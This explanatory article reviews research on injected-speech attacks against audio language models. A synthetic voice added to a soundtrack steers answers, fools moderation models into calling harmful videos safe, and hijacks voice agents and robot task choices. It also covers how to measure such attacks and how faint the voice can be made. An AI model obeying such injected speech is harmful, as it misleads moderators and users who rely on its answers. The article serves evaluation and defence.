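# Injected speech in attacks on audio AI models: how volume, repetition and timing affect success and detection

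## What injected speech is and why it matters who can hear it

Injected speech is speech that someone adds to a recording to change an AI model's answers about it. The attacks target audio language models, which take sound as input, sometimes with video, and answer in text or speech. Companies build these models into voice assistants, and people use them to summarise recordings or answer questions about videos. The added speech can be loud or faint and can occur once or many times, and a person who plays the recording may or may not notice it.

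Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, open with an example in which a model correctly answers a question about a video of a cat. When they add a synthetic voice naming a horse to the soundtrack and put text on the screen, the model answers "horse" instead. Speech can also work without the text. In their main speech tests, they leave every frame unchanged and add a voice that reads out a wrong option for a multiple-choice question about the video as though it were the answer, repeating it until the clip ends. Six of the eight models tested picked that option far more often than they did without the voice.

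The attacker in these tests needs little more than the chance to edit the file before the model receives it. Chen and Ghadiyaram assume the attacker has no access to the model's internals and no control over its standing instructions. They call the method "audio typography", after older attacks in which words written in a picture mislead a model that takes images as input.

### How a model takes in sound

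A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, the model on which Chen and Ghadiyaram ran many of their tests, processes this list. The system first converts the recording to 16,000 numbers per second. From these it computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the audio encoder then condenses the chart into one vector for about every 40 milliseconds of sound. If the sound belongs to a video, the system splits the pictures and sound into two-second chunks and alternates between the two. The language model processes all of this, along with any typed question, as one sequence.

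Newer models process audio in much the same way but divide it into segments of different lengths. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each audio vector covers about 160 milliseconds. Google's *Audio understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a rate of 32 tokens (the units a language model processes) per second of audio and states that Gemini combines multi-channel audio into a single channel. Putting the extra voice only in the left channel would therefore not keep it separate from the other audio.

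The original soundtrack and the added voice are combined into one waveform before the sound reaches the language model. The vectors the model receives include a position in time, but they don't record who added a sound or when it was added.

Training adds a further difficulty because its examples can treat speech in a video as either content to report or a request to carry out, and the model has to work out which from context. The Qwen2.5-Omni report prints two sample conversations from its training format. In the first, the user types a question about what two people in a video are saying, and the correct reply reports their words. In the second, the user types nothing, a person in the video asks aloud for a description of whoever is in front of them, and the correct reply gives the description. An attacker's sentence could therefore succeed either as a false statement about the video or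 as an instruction. Chen and Ghadiyaram leave open how much each contributes.

### Gain, RMS and decibels

Mixing adds two lists of numbers together, one instant at a time:

mixed = original + gain × injected speech

The gain is a single factor that scales the injected waveform before it is added. At gain 0 the voice is silent, and at gain 1 it is added as the speech synthesiser produced it. Chen and Ghadiyaram often call the gain "volume" and set it to 2 by default.

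Engineers commonly state the strength of a waveform as its root mean square, or RMS. They square every number in the list, take the average, and take the square root of that. For a waveform with T samples a₁ to a_T:

RMS = √((a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T²) / T)

RMS squares the samples because a sound wave swings above and below zero, so a plain average is near zero however strong the sound is. For example, the samples 3, −4, 3 and −4 have an average of −0.5 and an RMS of about 3.5. Multiplying a waveform by a gain multiplies its RMS by the same factor. RMS is a physical quantity that only roughly tracks perceived loudness, which also depends on pitch and on whatever else is playing.

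The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio between two strengths on a logarithmic scale. For amplitudes, and so for RMS, the formula is:

decibels = 20 × log₁₀(strength / reference strength)

Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB, and a tenfold increase adds 20 dB. Applied to the gains that matter most in the experiments on injected speech, the formula gives these values:

| Gain | Level relative to the same speech at gain 1 | Power relative to the same speech at gain 1 |
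|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −26 dB | 1/400 |
| 0.25 | −12 dB | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0 dB | 1 |
| 2 | +6 dB | 4 |
| 8 | +18 dB | 64 |

Decibel figures here are relative to the synthesised speech at gain 1, not to the soundtrack, so a figure like −26 dB does not by itself show that the voice is inaudible. Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10 at gain 1, and therefore 0.025 at gain 0.25. At the lower gain, the voice is about 2 dB stronger than the rest of the recording in a quiet clip with an RMS of 0.02, but 18 dB weaker in a noisy clip with an RMS of 0.2. The strength of the voice at gain 1 also varies, because speech synthesisers differ in how loud their output is. Chen and Ghadiyaram tried three synthesisers at gain 1 without matching their loudness.

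An attacker can vary the volume, repetition and timing of a given phrase in a given voice. Repetition is the number of times the phrase plays within the clip. Repeating the phrase puts the attacker's words in more of the vectors that reach the language model, without making the clip longer. Timing covers when the phrase starts and, if a user is talking to a voice assistant, how much of the user's speech it overlaps.

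Volume, repetition and timing are hard to study separately because changing one can affect the others. If a phrase repeats throughout the recording, varying its start time is not useful. Playing a phrase four times at the same gain adds more sound than playing it once, so the RMS of the whole mix will normally rise. Each repeat also gives a listener another chance to notice a faint phrase they missed the first time.

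### Ordinary speech and optimised perturbations

Injected speech contains words that a listener would recognise if it were isolated and turned up. An optimised perturbation, by contrast, is a sound computed to push a model towards a particular output, and it need not sound like speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed nearly inaudible changes to recordings that made DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, transcribe any phrase they chose. They knew all of the recogniser's parameters and fed it the files directly instead of playing them through the air.

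Carlini and Wagner's first method produced changes that were on average 31 dB below the original recording. This figure is not comparable to the −26 dB that corresponds to a gain of 0.05, because they compared the peak level of the change with the peak level of the original recording.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to an audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They played computed noise from a laptop, recorded it with a phone, and got the output they wanted from the model. They too relied on full access to the model.

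Injected speech is much easier for an attacker to produce than computed noise, since it takes only a text-to-speech program and something to say. But a defender who runs a speech recogniser over the soundtrack may find the injected words in the transcript, where computed noise may leave nothing unusual. Some attacks have features of both. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from spoken instructions and distorts many of them until people struggle to follow the words but a model may still extract them. Like ordinary speech, this distorted speech can be made without access to the model's internals, but a listener may take it for noise.

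### Who is listening

An attacker who wants injected speech to go unheard usually has to make it quieter or use it sparingly, which may weaken its effect on the model. Whether the attacker has a reason to accept that depends on who is listening.

In automated moderation, a model may label an upload without any person playing it first. The injected voice can then be as loud as the attacker likes, at least until the video goes public and viewers start to complain. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested this by having Qwen2.5-Omni-7B label videos as harmful or harmless. The videos came from MetaHarm, a collection of YouTube videos covering physical harm, harassment and addictive content. With the soundtracks untouched, the model caught only 26.16% of the harmful videos. This fell to 20.41% when a voice recited a few reassuring words, and to 8.04% when it called the video safe and healthy and named the label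 to return. The longer message had a similar effect on harmful images from another benchmark, I2P, shown as still videos, where detection fell from 35.56% to 13.51%.

The injected speech pushed the model's answers towards "harmless" whatever the video contained. In a follow-up run, Chen and Ghadiyaram added the same sentence to benign videos, and the model labelled those harmful less often too. This effect is enough for someone trying to get a harmful video past the filter, but a test on harmful videos alone would have wrongly suggested that the voice hid the harmful content.

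The sentence also combines a claim about the video with an instruction about the answer, so we cannot tell from the drop to 8.04% whether the model treated the claim as evidence or followed the instruction. The recited words contained only the claim and had a much smaller effect. This is only weak evidence that the model followed the instruction, because the two scripts also differ in length and phrasing.

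A person using a voice assistant is an inattentive listener. Liu and colleagues study an outsider whose speech overlaps a user's spoken request to an assistant that can operate a phone. The user is within earshot but is busy talking and not checking for a second voice. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a similar victim, whose device picks up a sound that an attacker plays nearby. The attacker does not need to make the sound inaudible to such a user. It is enough that the user takes it for background noise, or hears a voice but cannot make out the command. A study that reports only whether people *could* hear the sound will therefore overstate how much protection a distracted user provides.

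A robot may or may not have someone nearby who can hear injected speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B two camera images and a spoken instruction and had it choose among ten tasks, such as opening a particular drawer, over 200 trials. When they kept the real instruction and added a voice specifying a different task, the model chose the attacker's task 50 times and the correct task 150 times. With no added speech, or with a voice making an irrelevant remark about the lights, it chose the correct task 180 times, some other wrong task 20 times and never the attacker's. The misleading speech therefore reduced correct choices by 30 rather than 50, because the model already chose wrongly 20 times without it. When they also wrote the attacker's task on the front camera image, the model chose that task 140 times.

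In these trials, the model only picked a task from a list, and no robot carried it out. Unlike the picture in the cat test, which contradicts a voice that says "horse", a picture of a closed drawer does not show which of two speakers the robot should obey.

The most demanding listener is a reviewer who already suspects tampering and can replay a passage, turn it up, or put the soundtrack through a speech recogniser. Videos often contain narration and background talk, so the reviewer has to hear a voice and also decide whether it belongs. People are unreliable at the related task of telling whether speech is artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in which listeners correctly spotted synthetic speech about 73% of the time, and playing them examples beforehand helped only slightly. That figure is little guide to how often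 a reviewer would succeed, because the reviewer has to find a second voice, possibly a very faint one, underneath everything else in the recording.

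## Measuring whether the speech changed the model's answer

The basic test of whether injected speech changed a model's answer asks the model each question twice, once with the original recording and once with the speech added, keeping everything else the same. The experimenter chooses a task whose answers are easy to check and, for each question, picks a wrong answer as the attacker's target. The experimenter then calculates two scores for each set of replies. Accuracy is the share of replies that match the correct answer, and the attack success rate is the share that match the attacker's target. The attack success rate on the original recordings is called the clean rate, and it measures how often the model gives the attacker's answer without the injected speech.

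Chen and Ghadiyaram ran this test on eight models: two from the Qwen Omni series, four Gemini models, and two older research systems, PandaGPT and ChatBridge. One of their benchmarks, WorldSense, has 1,585 four-option questions about videos, many of them long and full of speech. In another, MMA-Bench, the model labels what a clip shows (visual questions) or what it sounds like (audio questions), with 49 possible labels. They chose the attacker's answer at random from the wrong ones, added synthetic speech at gain 2, and repeated it over the whole clip. They scored the replies with fixed text-matching rules, and each figure is the average of three runs.

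### Subtracting the clean rate

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the attacker's option on 60.57% of WorldSense questions with the voice playing and on 17.67% without it. Only the rise of 42.90 points is evidence that the speech changed its answers, because the 17.67% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. Each question has three wrong options, one of which is the attacker's, so roughly a third of the model's errors should land on that option by chance. The model got 51.29% of the questions wrong without the voice, and a third of that is 17.1%.

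| Model on WorldSense | Accuracy without speech | Accuracy with speech | Clean rate | Attack success rate | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.72% | 24.87% | 14.35% | 61.39% | 47.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.71% | 24.10% | 17.67% | 60.57% | 42.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.33% | 29.08% | 19.66% | 56.27% | 36.61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.27% | 37.22% | 9.53% | 43.41% | 33.88 |
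| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.70% | 36.21% | 14.58% | 48.33% | 33.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.13% | 51.74% | 10.03% | 32.18% | 22.15 |
| ChatBridge | 33.57% | 31.36% | 27.42% | 29.82% | 2.40 |
| PandaGPT | 29.48% | 29.40% | 25.27% | 25.75% | 0.48 |

The injected speech affected Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by nearly the same amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash looks about five points safer on attack success rate alone because it makes fewer mistakes even without the speech.

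On the audio questions of a third benchmark, Music-AVQA, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 18.60% of the time with the injected speech. Its clean rate was 18.83%, so the speech produced no net movement towards that answer.

Accuracy alone can also understate how often the speech changed the model's answer. On WorldSense, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell by 24.61 points, while the share of answers choosing the attacker's option rose by 42.90 points. The remaining increase of about 18 points came from questions the model would have got wrong anyway, where it switched from another wrong option to the attacker's.

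With 1,585 questions, a rate near 60% has a 95% sampling margin of about 2.4 points either way, and repeating the run on the same questions does not shrink that margin. The choice of benchmark questions might explain ChatBridge's rise of 2.40 points, but the rises for the first six models in the table are far too large to be explained that way.

### Smaller effects on MMA-Bench

The same models were much harder to steer on MMA-Bench. Clean rates there are at or near zero because a model choosing among 49 labels seldom picks the attacker's by chance. With injected speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still gave the attacker's label on 24.27% of visual questions and 34.93% of audio questions. Qwen3-Omni-30B, which had the highest attack success rate on WorldSense, gave it on only 5.17% of visual and 11.94% of audio questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave it on 0.76% and 6.69%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 0.15% and 1.67%.

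The script may be part of the reason. On WorldSense the voice presents a complete answer option as the answer to the question, whereas on MMA-Bench it only names an object. The questions also differ in difficulty. Gemini 3.7 Flash answers 97.25% of the visual questions correctly without the voice, and injected speech may be less likely to change an answer when the model is confident in it. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-Omni-30B answered only 57.39% of the audio questions correctly without the voice and still rarely adopted the attacker's label. The main tests change the script, the questions and the number of possible answers together, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

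MMA-Bench also shows that speech can disrupt a model without steering it toward the attacker's answer. PandaGPT lost 10.21 points of accuracy on the visual questions but gave the attacker's label on only 0.76% of them. This would be a good result only for an attacker who doesn't need a particular wrong answer.

### Two studies that define success differently

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-audio, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and Phi-4-multimodal in four attack scenarios. In one, the model has to say where a conversation is taking place when a sound such as a flushing toilet accompanies it. In another, a spoken question competes with the one the user typed. A third adds a gender-stereotyped remark before the model judges the speaker's abilities. In the last, the model rates a clip's emotion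 or sound quality while a voice says that the clip sets the standard for top marks.

They score robustness, so high numbers are good for the defender. For the first two scenarios they use a Defense Success Rate, the share of attacks that fail. It has no term for the clean rate, so a model that places a conversation in a bathroom with or without the flushing sound could count as a victim. The other two scores do compare replies with and without the added speech. For the stereotype scenario, raters mark each reply for harmlessness and consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Context Robustness Score is

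score = 1 / (1 + |change in mean mark| + |change in variance|)

A model whose marks stay the same scores 1. If its average mark falls by the full length of the scale and the variance stays the same, it still scores 0.5, so 0.5 is a terrible result even though it looks like half marks.

For the rating scenario they use a Judgment Robustness Index:

index = 1 − (|shift in the bad clips' rating| / |normal gap between good and bad clips|) × (1 − p)

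Here p is the p-value of the shift, corrected for multiple tests, and it reduces the penalty when the shift could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model normally gives good clips a 5 and bad clips a 1, and the injected voice raises the bad clips' score to 4. The shift covers three quarters of the gap, so if p is near zero, the index is about 0.25.

No model did well in every scenario, and a single robustness figure for a model would hide how much its results vary between scenarios. When a spoken question competed with the typed one, GPT-4o-audio withstood 3% of the attacks, while Phi-4-multimodal withstood 94%. But in the stereotype scenario, GPT-4o-audio scored 0.99, the best of the five models.

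Liu and colleagues study attacks that try to make an agent, a model that can operate software tools, take an action. They give eleven agents a sandbox of more than 50 simulated tools and write 200 pairs of instructions, each with an ordinary request and a harmful one. The harmful speech overlaps the user's speech and comes in ten altered forms, producing 2,160 attack clips in total. Each agent first receives the ordinary request alone, then the mixture. Another language model, Qwen-Max, compares the logs from the two runs to determine whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and, separately, whether it completed the user's task.

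The clean rate matters less here. A request to turn up the air conditioning gives an agent no reason to switch off the burglar alarm, so nearly every success is caused by the attack. The judge is the weaker part of the measurement. Liu and colleagues treat its verdicts as an aid and warn that a harmful tool call in the sandbox does not prove that a deployed product would do the same.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how far an imperfect judge can distort a result:

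expected measured rate = true rate × share of real successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. For instance, it would measure 60% if it caught 90% of the successes and wrongly counted 30% of the failures as successes. Text matching on multiple-choice answers, as in WorldSense, leaves less room for this sort of error, though it can still misread a rambling reply.

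Chouldechova and colleagues also show that the success rate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. They sent each plain harmful request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, a text model, with highly random sampling and no attack added. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try. The three audio studies also count different events, so comparing Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 60.57% on WorldSense with the 69.10% that Liu and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro does not show which model is easier to attack.

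### Controls for noise, wording and voice

A rise above the clean rate shows that adding the speech changed some answers. It leaves open whether the words did it, since any extra sound covers part of the original recording and might confuse the model. Chen and Ghadiyaram checked this on WorldSense by changing what they added:

| Added sound | Attack success rate, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Attack success rate, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
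|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.00% | 15.62% |
| Random speech | 17.06% | 13.47% |
| Weak cue: only the letter of the attacker's option | 23.16% | 33.47% |
| Strong cue: the text of the option | 64.03% | 35.58% |
| A sentence that another language model wrote for the question | 81.82% | 61.42% |

Noise and random speech left both models close to their clean rates and changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points, so nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the specific words in the injected speech.

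*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check using SAKURA, a set of questions about the animal, emotion, gender or language in a recording. They added a voice speaking a wrong option, no stronger than the original sound. Accuracy fell from 65.9% to 29.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 73.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-Omni, and from 68.2% to 21.8% for Audio Flamingo 3. With white noise as strong as the recording, or 10 dB weaker, the three models scored 58.8%, 68.9% and 61.4%. The noise was sometimes stronger than the voice but lowered accuracy much less, so the voice is very unlikely to have worked by drowning out the recording.

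Instead of an attack success rate, one paper reports "clean-answer consistency", the share of questions on which the model makes the same choice with and without the disturbance. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this was 81.0% under noise and 38.7% under the injected voice. The measure needs no answer key, so it would be useful for unlabelled recordings. It does not distinguish changes to the attacker's option from other changes, and a model that gives the same wrong answers with and without the disturbance scores 100%.

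In Chen and Ghadiyaram's test on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, replacing the option's letter with its text raised the attack success rate by about 41 points, with the question and the attacker's aim unchanged. A test of volume therefore needs to use the same script at every level. Otherwise a faint voice with a persuasive sentence could beat a loud one with a poor sentence, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of volume. Even with a fixed script, the size of the effect on one model may not hold for others, since the same change of wording added only about two points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

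Figures are also safer to compare when they come from the same run. The strong cue has the same form as the script in the main WorldSense test, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the attacker's answer 35.58% of the time in one test and 48.33% in the other.

The choice of voice matters far less. Across several synthetic voices on WorldSense, the attack success rate ranged from 59.34% to 62.30% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 45.91% to 47.47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from sampling error.

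The program that generates the speech seems to matter more, but the evidence is unclear. At gain 1 on the audio questions of MMA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 29.03% of the time with Edge-TTS, 31.00% with gTTS and 38.75% with Piper. On the visual questions, the rates were 13.22%, 13.37% and 15.96%, respectively. Piper's lead might come from clearer speech or from louder speech, because Chen and Ghadiyaram did not match the programs' loudness. Scaling all three to the same RMS before mixing would have removed the most obvious difference. The comparison does show that the attack does not depend on one company's speech software.

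### When a low score reflects poor hearing

PandaGPT had the smallest rise on WorldSense, but that doesn't make it a good choice for security. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute its resistance to weak speech recognition, since speech it can't understand can't mislead it. Other work supports this explanation. Su, Lan and colleagues (*PandaGPT*, 2023) trained the system only on pairs of images and text, and it handles sound through a separate encoder that places images and audio in a shared space. In *AIR-Bench* (2024), a test of audio models, PandaGPT scored 3.58 out of 10 on open questions about speech, while two Qwen-Audio models scored 6.47 and 7.04. PandaGPT did better on natural sounds, scoring 5.46.

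Speech recognition probably explains only part of PandaGPT's results. Its accuracy on WorldSense was 29.48% before any speech was added, and guessing would give 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its replies are also hard to score. In *AIR-Bench*, exact matching could match only 30.8% of them to one of the answer options. PandaGPT also lost ten points on the visual questions of MMA-Bench, which shows that added sound does affect it, even if it mostly doesn't recognize the words.

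An agent that follows instructions badly can also look secure. Among the eleven agents that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate, 26.95%, but it completed only 42% of users' tasks without an attack and 10.10% under attack. In at least 63% of the attacked trials, it did neither what the user wanted nor what the attacker wanted. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 69.10%, but it completed 93% of users' tasks without an attack and 41% under attack. Completing the user's task doesn't show that an agent ignored the attacker. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate and its task completion rate under attack add up to 110%, so the judge must have credited it with both tasks in at least a tenth of the trials.

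Across all eleven agents, the more capable ones tend to be easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.8 between clean task completion and attack success rate. The exception is Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which completed the most tasks without an attack (93.50%) but had a below-average attack success rate (45.10%, against an average of 49.37%). Hou and colleagues likewise find that models that follow instructions well are generally less robust, though each of their trend lines is based on only five models.

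Their Judgment Robustness Index has a similar limitation. A model that rates every clip 3, regardless of the audio, gets a perfect score because its ratings don't shift when the voice is added. SALMONN scored 0.97 for emotion and 0.99 for sound quality, but the index alone cannot show whether it judged the clips consistently or ignored the audio.

One remedy is to test whether the model can use speech at all. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added a voice that named either the wrong answer or the correct one, at similar or lower power than the original recording. On SAKURA's animal questions, the voice naming the wrong answer cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from about 75% to about 25%. They also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely Audio Flamingo 3's written reasoning matched its reasoning on the clean recording.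 The rating was 4.25 when the voice named the correct answer and 3.04 when it named the wrong one, so the model was clearly processing the words. If neither voice affected a model that often erred on the clean recordings, the first explanation to check would be that it processes speech poorly.

### Shifts behind an unchanged answer

A model can also hear the voice, move towards the attacker's answer, and stop short of giving it. The attack success rate records nothing in that case. Chen and Ghadiyaram looked for such movement inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 113 WorldSense questions. The language model processes its input in 28 successive layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. They applied the model's own final step to the output of every layer, which gave a score for each answer letter at each stage, and compared the scores with and without the voice:

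shift = change in the attacker's option − average change in the other wrong options

If the correct answer is A and the attacker wants B, the shift is the change in B's score minus the average change in C's and D's. Comparing B with the other wrong options helps distinguish a push towards B from a general loss of confidence in A.

The shift stayed near zero in the early layers and turned positive in the late ones. At layer 25 it was positive on 105 of the 113 questions. The model answered 28 of the questions correctly both with and without the voice, and on 27 of those the shift was still positive, although smaller. We would expect about 14 if the voice had no consistent effect on the shift's direction.

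The count shows which way the speech pushed the model, but little about how strongly. Because the formula leaves out the correct answer, it does not show how close any of the 28 came to flipping. Still, a correct answer at one setting is poor evidence that the speech had no effect, and a stronger version of the same speech might change the answer. Testers who can read a model's answer scores should record them along with the answers. Those who see only the final text would have to strengthen the speech until answers start to change.

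## Measuring the change with signal statistics and a speech recogniser

An attack success rate does not measure how much the recording changed, so a study needs a second figure for that. A computer can calculate one from the original and mixed files without any listeners, and anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same result. However, the formulas measure physical or statistical properties of the sound, which may not indicate whether a person would notice the injected voice.

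Chen and Ghadiyaram use five measures: RMS increase, spectral entropy shift, spectral flatness shift, CLAP variance shift and target recall. Studies of optimised perturbations more often report a signal-to-noise ratio or the peak-based decibels of Carlini and Wagner. Nearly all of these require the original recording, and target recall requires knowing the attacker's target answer. Unlike an experimenter, a moderator reviewing an upload usually has neither the original recording nor the target answer.

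### RMS increase and signal-to-noise ratio

RMS increase is a subtraction, which Chen and Ghadiyaram average over clips:

RMS increase = RMS(mixed) − RMS(original)

They describe it as the strength of the injected audio relative to the original. But a difference between two RMS values also depends on how loud the original is. If the voice and the soundtrack are uncorrelated, meaning that their waveforms have no tendency to rise and fall together, their powers add:

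RMS(mixed) = √(RMS(original)² + RMS(injected)²)

If the voice is exactly as strong as the soundtrack, adding it raises the RMS by about 0.008 in a quiet clip with an original RMS of 0.02, and by about 0.083 in a noisy clip with an original RMS of 0.2. Loud clips can therefore dominate an average of these increases over many clips.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) avoids this by dividing. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, give the usual formula:

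SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of original / power of added sound)

Power here is the square of RMS. The original soundtrack is the signal and the injected speech is the noise, so a lower SNR means the speech is stronger relative to the soundtrack. Both clips in the example have an SNR of 0 dB.

RMS increase and SNR both average over the whole file, which dilutes a short phrase. Take a 20-second clip with a steady soundtrack, and add a 2-second phrase that is as strong as the soundtrack beneath it and uncorrelated with it. While the phrase plays, the power doubles, and the level rises by 10 × log₁₀(2), or 3 dB. Over the whole clip, the average power is (18 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 1.1 times the original, a rise of only 0.4 dB. With a soundtrack RMS of 0.1, the figures are:

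| Measure | While the phrase plays | Whole clip, one play | Whole clip, four plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in level | 3.0 dB | 0.4 dB | 1.5 dB |
| SNR | 0 dB | 10 dB | 4 dB |
| RMS increase | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

A listener hears the phrase at its local strength, so the whole-clip figures make a single play look much fainter than it is. The figures also don't depend on where in the clip the phrase falls. When Chen and Ghadiyaram moved the phrase from the start of the clip to 8 seconds in, the RMS increase stayed the same, as expected from the arithmetic, whether the new position was under a burst of applause or in silence.

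Pauses in speech can lower a recording's quality score because nothing masks the added sound there. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports on about four hours of Polish speech with computed noise added at an SNR of 27 dB, so the noise had about 1/500 of the speech's power. The recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, an automatic estimate of intelligibility, but only 3.0 on PESQ, an estimate of sound quality that runs up to about 4.5. The PESQ score was reduced mainly by a steady hiss between words, which may be faintly audible because the local SNR in those pauses is far below 27 dB.

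STOI and PESQ can disagree more sharply than this. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), recordings with one strength of computed noise averaged about 0.90 on STOI but only about 1.7 on PESQ. Both scores were built for speech, and the paper describes them as less informative for music. They also suit injected speech poorly because they estimate damage to the original sound, which can remain perfectly intelligible while a second voice is plainly audible.

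One way to reduce the dilution is to calculate the SNR in short segments and average the results, which gives the segmental SNR:

segmental SNR = average over segments of 10 × log₁₀(power of original in segment / power of added sound in segment)

*Dompteur* (2021), which presents a defence meant to force optimised perturbations into the audible range, uses segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality and checks the conclusion with listeners. For injected speech, segmental SNR should be averaged only over the segments in which the voice plays. In other segments the added sound has zero power and the ratio is infinite, so including them would make the average depend on the software's upper limit for the ratio.

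### Peak-based decibels

Carlini and Wagner compare the highest point of the added waveform with the highest point of the original:

relative level = 20 × log₁₀(peak of added sound / peak of original)

A more negative figure means a smaller addition. Because each peak is a single sample, the figure is the same whether a phrase plays once or ten times. It can also fall without the injected voice becoming quieter. For example, a door slam in the original recording that peaks four times as high as anything else lowers the figure by 12 dB. Carlini and Wagner concede that the metric "may not be a perfect measure of distortion", but expect a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible.

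Two alterations of the same recording can have similar SNRs but very different peak-based levels. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) lists both figures for a clip of drilling altered by two methods. The SNRs are 27.0 and 28.0 dB, while the peak-based levels are −18.4 and −29.3 dB, probably because one method produced noise with higher peaks for about the same total power.

Vadillo and Santana tested the peak measure against human hearing. They computed perturbations for one-second recordings of spoken commands and applied the threshold from earlier work, which had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable. In ten of the eleven classes that contain speech, more than 90% of the perturbations passed. But 18 people asked to tell altered clips from originals were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings and 91.7% for medium ones. For loud recordings they were right 55.6%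 of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They propose adding a second measure, which uses the average absolute height of the waveform, and applying both measures separately to the spoken part of a clip and to the background around it. The added measure is:

mean-based level = 20 × log₁₀(average |added sound| / average |original|)

On this measure, about half the clips were above −20 dB in the background parts, which fits what the listeners heard. The choice of measure can even reverse which of two clips ranks as louder. The paper's demonstration page, also titled *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes one clip at −25 dB and another at −35 dB on the peak measure. The page's proposed evaluation puts them at −9 and −8 dB respectively, which makes the second clip slightly louder instead of 10 dB quieter.

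### The broadcasting standard for loudness

Broadcasters have a standard method for estimating how loud a programme sounds. The International Telecommunication Union sets it out in ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), better known as BS.1770, and ITU lists the November 2023 version as in force. The method first passes each channel through two filters, together called K-weighting. One accounts for the acoustic effect of the listener's head, and the other reduces low frequencies. It then averages the squared samples, adds up the channels with a fixed weight for each, and converts the sum to a logarithmic scale:

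loudness = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(sum of weight × mean square of filtered channel)

The unit of loudness is LKFS, and a step of 1 LKFS equals 1 dB. For whole programmes, the method divides the audio into overlapping 400-millisecond blocks and discards those below −70 LKFS. It then measures the loudness of the remaining blocks and discards any that are more than 10 dB below that figure.

Change in LKFS would be a better measure than RMS increase, because turning the whole file up or down would not affect it. The filtering in LKFS may add less than expected. In the ITU's tests on single-channel broadcast material, an earlier version of the measure correlated at 0.98 with listeners' loudness judgements, and an unfiltered mean square did almost as well.

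The larger limitation is that the method estimates the loudness of all the sound together. In the listening tests for the multichannel version, ITU told participants to match the overall sound, not just the speech. A voice can be easy to pick out without making a programme noticeably louder. ITU also cautions that overall loudness is itself an estimate, and that its uncertainty depends on the listener, the material and the listening conditions.

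The rule for dropping quiet blocks can make programme loudness even less sensitive to injected speech. Suppose a soundtrack runs at −20 LKFS except for a 2-second pause at −50, and someone adds a voice at −35 during the pause. The voice is 15 dB above its surroundings and probably easy to hear. But the cut-off for this clip is about −30 LKFS, so the calculation discards the blocks in the pause with or without the voice, and the programme loudness barely changes. For injected speech, it makes more sense to measure the K-weighted loudness of the voice and of the soundtrack over the same few seconds, keep every block, and report the difference.

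### Spectral entropy and spectral flatness

The next two measures concern how a sound's power is distributed. Both start from the spectrogram, in which each cell holds the power in one frequency band during one short frame. To calculate spectral entropy, Chen and Ghadiyaram divide the power in every cell by the total for the recording, so that the shares p add up to 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

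entropy shift = |H(mixed) − H(original)|

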